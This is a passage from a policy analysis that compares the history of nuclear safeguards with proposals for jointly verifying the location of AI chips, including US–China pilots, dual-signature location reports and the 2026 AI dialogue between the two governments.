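India had a stronger case because the United States had agreed in 1963 to sell it two reactors for Tarapur, near Bombay, and to supply all their enriched fuel for 30 years. The IAEA inspected the plant. After 1978 the United States also wanted inspectors in India's other plants, but India refused, saying that one party could not rewrite a contract on its own.

President Carter approved another shipment of fuel in 1980. The House of Representatives voted to block it, and the Senate let it through by two votes. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Inspections at Tarapur continued, but India did not accept full-scope safeguards.

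American pressure thus preserved the inspections India had already accepted but failed to extend them. It also gave India a lasting reason to distrust American supply contracts. The November 2026 rule on remote access could likewise lead data centre owners in Southeast Asia to distrust such contracts, because it set new conditions for chips they had already installed.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

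In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States tried and failed to stop the deal. Brazil had not joined the NPT, so the IAEA's agreement covered the technology as well as the equipment. If Brazil built another plant using essentially the same process within 20 years, it would have to put that plant under safeguards too.

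The rule had an obvious weakness, because engineers could learn to handle uranium gas in the inspected programme and use the skill in a secret one based on a different process. Fischer cites reports that this happened in Brazil. The German enrichment method proved uneconomic, and Brazil finished only a small part of the planned programme. Argentina also built a nuclear industry while rejecting the NPT.

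After years of outside pressure, Argentina and Brazil created their own joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991. Both had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites. Under ABACC, each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects alongside them. Both countries later joined the NPT.

This is the closest nuclear case to two rivals agreeing to equal checks. It suggests that a state may accept checks from a neighbour on equal terms even if it has refused them from a supplier. But Brazil and Argentina were on good terms by then and neither had a bomb, so they gave up much less than the United States and China would under a comparable agreement on AI.

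### What moved, and what the suppliers kept

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of major nuclear exports to non-nuclear states. By the end of 1995, India, Israel and Pakistan were the only likely buyers the condition affected. The group made an exception for India in 2008 at the urging of the United States. The Arms Control Association reports that all three countries have put some civilian plants under IAEA inspection.

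| Stage | Who inspected | Who received the records | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supply agreements, from 1955 | American officials | The US government | The United States, by stopping supplies or recalling material |
| Transfers to the IAEA, from 1963 | IAEA staff | The IAEA | The Board, by limited penalties and a report to the UN; the United States, by stopping supplies |
| NPT safeguards, from 1971 | IAEA staff, with Euratom's in its member states | The IAEA, from national or Euratom accounts | The Board, by limited penalties; the Security Council, after a report by the Board; suppliers, by stopping supplies |
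| Full-scope supply condition, 1992 | IAEA staff | The IAEA | The same bodies, with the main suppliers now following one rule |

The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna took over inspections and records, but the supplier countries kept the power to refuse supplies and later used it to make the international system stricter. A joint system for AI chips could likewise leave the United States free to decide who may buy them, although China would probably regard such a system as only partly joint.

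### What safeguards missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect its declared reactor fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found this fuel untouched. They also found a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people and tried at least three methods of enriching uranium. Much of the programme's imported enrichment equipment had come from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

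Routine inspections had checked declared material at declared places, as the rules required. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so at an undeclared site and had no intelligence about where to look. After the war, it had the Security Council's authority to go anywhere in Iraq, and the United States supplied information about suspicious sites.

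The IAEA also misjudged how often to inspect Iraq. It assumed that a country would need 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for its first bomb, but it set the frequency of visits by the amount in each reactor. Iraq had more than 25 kilograms in all, divided between two reactors at the same research centre, so inspectors came only twice a year. Iraq later admitted that it had planned to combine the two stocks and make a bomb quickly, between inspections. Fischer calculates that inspectors would have visited at least four times a year if the IAEA had gone by the total. A treaty on AI chips could repeat the mistake if it set a threshold for each data centre and ignored what several could do together.

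Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board that finding secret sites required intelligence from governments, a right to visit at short notice and the Security Council's support. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counts 135 NPT members without nuclear weapons that had ratified an additional protocol by May 2023. The treaty's inspectors spent two decades checking declared material before they got better tools for finding undeclared material. Location checks on registered chips would similarly miss unregistered ones.

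### Supplier power and the buyer's alternatives

The United States dominates AI chips today at least as much as it dominated the Western nuclear trade in the 1950s. It could require buyers to accept international checks as a condition of the next chip sale, as it did when its nuclear agreements came up for amendment. This part of the comparison fits most host countries well.

After delivery, a supplier can stop a reactor fairly soon by withholding the fresh fuel it needs every year or two. A chip keeps working without its maker's help, unless Congress adopts something like Foster's operating licences. A chip supplier's leverage therefore depends more on the host's next purchase, since data centres replace their chips every few years.

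American dominance of the nuclear trade also faded. About twenty years after the first supply agreements, West Germany and France were selling technology that the United States wanted to withhold, and France later took over the fuel supply for Tarapur. Suppliers of AI chips may have less time because the industry changes so quickly. If the United States wants to use its position to create a joint system, it would do better to try before buyers can turn to Huawei.

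Countries with their own nuclear industries resisted safeguards longest. Pakistan's reactor in Karachi shows why. It first used Canadian fuel, and the IAEA knew from the shipments how much was going in. Then Pakistan began making its own fuel, and in 1981 the IAEA told its Board that it could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel there. Inspectors needed about a year to get extra measures accepted. China resembles India or Pakistan more than Japan, because it makes some of its own AI chips and no American sales record covers them.

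### Counting chips and counting uranium

In some ways chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Each chip has its own key, so an inspector who finds 9,999 of 10,000 knows that exactly one is missing. Uranium and plutonium often pass through a plant as liquid, gas or powder, and no measurement of them is exact. In a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, inspectors could not account for up to 0.3 percent of the material from ten tons of used fuel. That was acceptable for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. But in a plant that handled ten tons of plutonium, the same percentage error would be about 30 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a first bomb.

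AI chips are much harder to follow from owner to owner than nuclear fuel was. The fuel went from a few suppliers to a few dozen plants, mostly under government supervision, while AI chips number in the millions and pass through many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail, and they expect even random sampling to work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

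Secret nuclear work can also leave physical traces. From 1992 the IAEA tested Iraq's rivers, lakes and canals for isotopes that would indicate nuclear activity. A hidden data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so do many factories, and training an AI model leaves no distinctive trace in water.

The products of reactors and chips differ even more. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and safeguards on the fuel also covered the plutonium, so inspectors could still count it afterwards. The nearest equivalent for a chip is the model it trains, which its owner can copy abroad without moving the chip, so controls on chips would have to catch a violation before or during training.

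### No agency is waiting

When Japan asked for international inspectors in 1958, the IAEA already had a Statute, a Board and a clause allowing it to take over bilateral safeguards. But its first large transfer of safeguards came in 1963, six years after it opened. No comparable body exists for AI chips, although researchers have proposed several. Governments would have to create one and then agree on its rules before the United States could hand over any of its checks on chips.

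The IAEA had to earn trust after it was set up, and it did so slowly, through small jobs such as the Japanese research reactor. At different times, the Soviet Union, India, Euratom and most of America's own partners objected to its inspectors. A new chip inspectorate might likewise start small, with one willing host country and a few data centres.

### A buyer that is also the main rival

The comparison is weakest for rival countries, the case that matters most for a treaty between the United States and China. Nearly all the countries that accepted American nuclear inspectors were allies or neutral. The main rival, the Soviet Union, bought no reactors from the United States and never came under American supplier safeguards. The two countries inspected each other's missiles under separate treaties that gave both sides the same inspection rights. The Soviet Union opened a few civilian plants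 to the IAEA only in the 1980s, long after it had built its nuclear weapons.

China is both a rival and a would-be buyer of American chips, so checks on those chips would apply to its own AI programme. The Soviet Union supported nuclear safeguards because they applied to other countries, above all West Germany. China might support chip checks for a similar reason if it exported many AI chips itself, or feared that terrorists or a hostile neighbour would misuse them. The two governments could then agree on inspections in third countries while refusing them at home. Such an agreement would do little to limit American or Chinese AI development, but it could make hidden computing in other countries easier to find.

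The nuclear record therefore supports the modest claim that a supplier can hand its inspections in friendly or dependent countries to an international body, and that its existing rules can save that body time. Each handover required a deliberate decision. Diplomats had to write the clause, Japan had to volunteer, and Washington had to stop sending its own inspectors. This history gives no reason to expect that export checks will become international with time alone, or that a rival will accept them because the supplier's friends did.

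## How a national scheme could become a joint one

Under joint governance, the inspected states share control of the checking system's rules, keys, servers and data. Five questions help show how far a scheme has moved toward this arrangement.

| Question | Answer in late 2026 | Answer under joint governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Commerce, if the Act becomes law; Nvidia for its own tool | All parties together, and none can change them alone |
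| Who holds the keys? | Each chip holds its secret key, and Nvidia certifies which keys are genuine | Each chip still holds its key, but every party can check and certify it |
| Who runs the landmark servers? | Nvidia, for its own tool | Each party, or a body they control together |
| Who sees the data? | The customer and Nvidia, with BIS relying on audits | All parties receive the same agreed records |
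| Who decides what follows a violation? | BIS and American prosecutors; Nvidia can also stop selling | A joint commission examines the evidence, and each party may respond in agreed ways |

The present arrangements would change little if the American scheme grew. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark network and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check.

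A scheme can be joint in some respects and national in others. For example, Singapore could run its own landmark server while Nvidia still certified every key. Governments will probably find it hardest to share decisions about punishment. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring unanimous or supermajority approval to change the rules that chips would enforce automatically. Giving each government a veto would protect China from rules written by the US alone, but it could also let either government block an urgent repair.

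Four routes could lead from the American scheme to a joint one, and governments could follow several at once.

### Sharing the system with host countries

The United States could start with a country that already helps enforce its export rules. For example, it could let the Singaporean government run a landmark server and receive the same results as BIS. The two governments would need a written agreement on what data each may keep, how quickly each must tell the other about a suspicious result, and whose investigators visit the data centre.

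Two host countries have asked for data, but neither has asked for control of the checks. Malaysia wants a list of chip buyers, and Singapore has complained that the United States did not pass on all the information it requested.

A shared system would show whether two governments with different laws can work from the same record. But it would be weak preparation for a treaty with China, because the US government would still decide on licences and penalties, and American companies would still make the keys. The United States could also stop sharing data after a quarrel, while a host country that needed more chips would find it hard to do the same.

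### Handing the checks to auditors or an agency

An outside operator could also take over the checks. BIS could begin by accrediting private auditors, which it does not do yet, and letting them run landmark servers and inspect data centres. These firms would be independent of Nvidia, but the US government could withdraw their accreditation, so China would probably think the change made little difference.

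Aarne and Petrie expect that governments will eventually need an international body if they want to rely on guarantee processors, the protected devices that would sit beside AI chips. The body would set a standard design, oversee production, keep a register, and decide which chips were powerful enough to be covered.

Under their plan for production oversight, the body could lock manufacturing machines to the approved design, so that making anything else would need its representative's permission. Each major bloc could keep someone on site. Officials would send processors to randomly chosen testing centres and assign finished devices to customers as randomly as possible, so that someone who corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both AI training and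 dangerous research.

An agency that ran only location checks could be much smaller. It would need servers, staff, a secure register and a founding agreement, preferably with a clause like the one that let the International Atomic Energy Agency take over inspections from the United States.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about who should govern AI internationally. In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An agency might therefore have to start outside the UN with a few supplier and host countries, but China could then see it as an American club.

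### Matched pilots in the United States and China

The United States and China could also run identical trials at a few commercial data centres. Suppose each country registers 100 chips at one ordinary site, using Nvidia chips in the United States and Huawei chips in China. Each country runs a landmark server near the other's site. For the first three months, the engineers only measure normal delays and false alarms.

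Each host then secretly removes ten chips and may use any method to hide the loss. The visitors look for signs of cheating in the timed replies and may examine 20 chips of their choice. If they choose at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The results would show both sides how well pings and inspections work against a determined opponent.

At the prices IAPS estimated, the two landmark servers would cost less than $20,000 in their first year, though staff and security would add much more. Finding suitable agencies may be harder. The American side could use CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin, who give these budgets in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, add that China has no equivalent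 central body. Several ministries and the internet regulator share the work there.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, for example through voluntary commitments by companies or cooperation between AI safety institutes. Researchers are increasingly interested in a specifically US–China effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Its twelve authors, who include Chinese scholars, stress that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

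Even after a successful pilot, either government might still refuse to open its most important data centres. Each side could also learn from the pilot how to defeat the other's checks. Both would therefore be tempted to hold back their best methods, making the pilot a less reliable guide to how the checks would perform under a real treaty.

### A new design that keeps only the lessons

Engineers could instead treat the American export tool as a prototype and discard it. They would keep the data on normal network delays, the catalogue of smugglers' tricks and the methods of choosing random samples, but none of the American keys, servers or code. The first steps would be to publish a list of what a joint device must and must not be able to do, and then to fund an open project to design it.

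The enclosure that protects the device from tampering may be the hardest part to agree on. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if rival blocs can't cooperate closely enough to design one together, each could build its own, and one enclosure could be placed inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

Duplicating parts would cost more. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security measures rising from 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost. For a $30,000 chip, the difference would be $1,500, or $1.5 billion for a million chips.

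This work has some support in Washington. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up verification technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". But they also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, so Beijing might be suspicious of a design that came out of such a programme.

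The greatest weakness of this route is that it is slow. Baker and colleagues list getting secure designs into the leading AI chips as a separate challenge, and chips without the new design would remain in use for years. If a serious accident suddenly made both governments want an agreement, the export tool might be the only system already running.

### A location report with two signatures

A small change would put the timed check under joint control. Suppose a treaty lets a Malaysian company hold 10,000 AI chips as long as they stay within 1,000 km of Singapore. The United States fears that the chips will go to China, and China fears that they will go to a secret American project. Each country runs its own landmark server in Singapore. A location report counts only if both servers' timings show that the chip is close enough and both operators sign it.

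The check has four steps:

1. The American server sends the chip a new random number and times the signed reply.
2. The Chinese server does the same with a different random number.
3. The operators exchange their measurements and confirm that the same chip key signed both replies.
4. If both distance bounds are under 1,000 km, both operators sign one report giving the chip's identity, the time and the result.

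At the strict bound of 150 km per millisecond, the possible outcomes include these:

| American server | Chinese server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms, at most 600 km | 5 ms, at most 750 km | Both sign, and the report counts |
| 4 ms, at most 600 km | 20 ms, at most 3,000 km | No valid report, so the operators repeat the check |
| 4 ms, at most 600 km | China refuses to sign | No valid report, so China has to explain |

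The two servers don't have to give the same distance, and the 20-millisecond reply does not show that anyone has lied.

Under this rule, neither side has to trust the other's server. If China had secretly taken the chips, it could falsify its own server's result but would also need a false result from the American server. The United States would face the same obstacle if it had taken them.

Requiring two results also means more failed checks. If each server fails to clear an honest chip 5 percent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, both will clear it about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would fail the first attempt. After three attempts, only about nine would still have no valid report. In practice the number would be higher, because a badly configured firewall would block every attempt.

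Either government could also obstruct the system by refusing to sign reports. The treaty could require a written reason for each refusal within a week, or it could add a third server run by Singapore and accept any two of the three signatures. With the third server, neither rival could block a report alone, but each would have to trust Singapore not to help the other.

### The chip's key and its maker

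Requiring two signatures doesn't make the chip's own key trustworthy, because both servers test the same key. If somebody had extracted that key, or Nvidia had kept a copy when making the chip, a small computer in Singapore could answer both servers while the real chip was elsewhere. Both operators would then unknowingly sign a false report, and adding more servers would not help.

Nvidia also certifies which keys belong to real chips. If the US government secretly ordered it to certify 100 keys held in ordinary computers, those computers could pass for 100 chips at a declared site while the actual chips ran in a hidden data centre. Even if Nvidia would never do this, Chinese officials could not rule it out from the signatures. American officials would have the same doubt about Huawei's certificates.

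Inspectors could reduce the problem by switching on a random sample of chips and watching them sign. This would reveal a site full of ordinary computers, but not copies of the keys held elsewhere.

A stronger remedy would be to attach a separate processor with a second key that the other country had installed. A forger would then need both keys. But someone could still detach the processor from the AI chip, so both countries would have to trust the enclosure that held the processor and chip together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want them to be hard for the other to open. They advise against doing the same with the processor, because a deliberate flaw in it could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

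### Choices that keep joint use possible

Commerce could write its first rule to make later joint use easier, even if it had no plans to share the system. Changing the design after suppliers had shipped millions of chips would be much more expensive.

The rule could require suppliers to publish how a chip and a landmark server communicate, how the server allows for processing time, and what a location report contains. A Malaysian or Chinese agency could then build its own landmark server. Nvidia has published the code that runs on its customers' machines, but an outsider would also need details of the timing method. Publication would help attackers a little, but a system that depends on secrecy would be useless in a treaty.

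A check that collects very little data would also be easier to share. For most purposes, a joint body needs only the chip's identity, the time of the check and whether the chip passed. The operators could keep the raw timings for a few weeks in case of a dispute. Nvidia's location tool also gathers readings such as temperature and memory use, and Commerce could require that customers be able to run the location check without collecting them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that better AI analysis will let inspectors infer more from the same data, including things the inspected state never meant to reveal.

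Suppliers could give each chip a location key that is separate from the keys that protect customers' data or approve new firmware. A joint body could then certify the location key without gaining power over the rest of the chip. If the chip could accept certificates from more than one authority, China and the United States could each certify the key, and either could withdraw its own certificate without making the chip useless.

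The location check should also be unable to disable a chip. China's internet regulator has already treated tracking and remote shutdown as one threat, and a host country would worry about the same thing. If Congress passed Foster's planned bill on operating licences, engineers could at least separate the licensing function from the location check. Without a disabling function, governments would have to respond to a violation by other means.

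Outside testers could look for flaws before other governments have to rely on the system. Baker and colleagues suggest having companies and intelligence agencies try to break it, or having the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a public contest. For joint use, foreign researchers would need to take part too, because Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a finding of no flaws from an American laboratory alone.

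These choices would let negotiators share the scheme without replacing every chip, but none of them would give another country control of it.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are holding talks about AI, so far mostly about incidents and general risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Before the next summit, in Washington in September, American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

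After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also promised a communication channel for incidents. China was vaguer, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and prevent its misuse, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

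In November Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a more general version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether there was a separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

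VOA notes that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The September arrangements had no verification or enforcement mechanisms. War on the Rocks compares them to the voluntary steps that Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to reduce misunderstandings. Asia Society expects disagreements over access and verification to make any talks on AI safety fragile. There is no public sign that the two governments have discussed verifying each other's AI chips.

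The incident channel could still give officials practice in sharing technical information. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. If both governments hired such staff, those people could also help run a matched pilot.

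Even an incident channel would need information that AI companies in neither country currently supply, according to Lee and Hedlin, who also expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the two countries could probably discuss testing methods but are unlikely to set up a shared network of landmark servers.

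### Starting from inspectors and separate equipment

Sceptics would leave the export-control tool out of treaty planning. They think negotiators should begin with inspectors, informants and separate monitoring equipment, and add features inside the chips later if both sides come to trust those features. Otherwise, they argue, negotiators could spend years removing American control from a tool that does not show what a chip is computing.

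Much of Baker and colleagues' comparison supports this order. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas security features inside the chips may come from suppliers that the other side doesn't trust. However, the case for separate equipment is weaker than for inspectors and informants, because the equipment also needs substantial research before it could stop a determined state from cheating.

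Cameras have been used in verification for longer. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors use cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and that the United Nations once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. A modern system would have to guard against AI-generated video, so they suggest placing each camera within view of another and adding laser scanners. Anyone cheating would then have to defeat several devices at once. Such a system could show that nobody had carried chips out of a room, without needing signatures from the chips.

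Inspections are not an easy alternative, though. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit sites to check, but they could also have used the visits to spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

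Inspectors could still use the export tool's signature check. An inspector in a data centre could disconnect a server from the outside network, plug in a small device that sends a random number, and check the chip's signature on the spot. This would need no landmark servers and would track nothing after the inspector left. It would show that a working chip with a registered key was in that room, even if a copy of the key existed somewhere else. Chinese officials who rejected remote location checks might find this easier to accept, but they and the Americans would first have to agree on a list of the chips that should be there.
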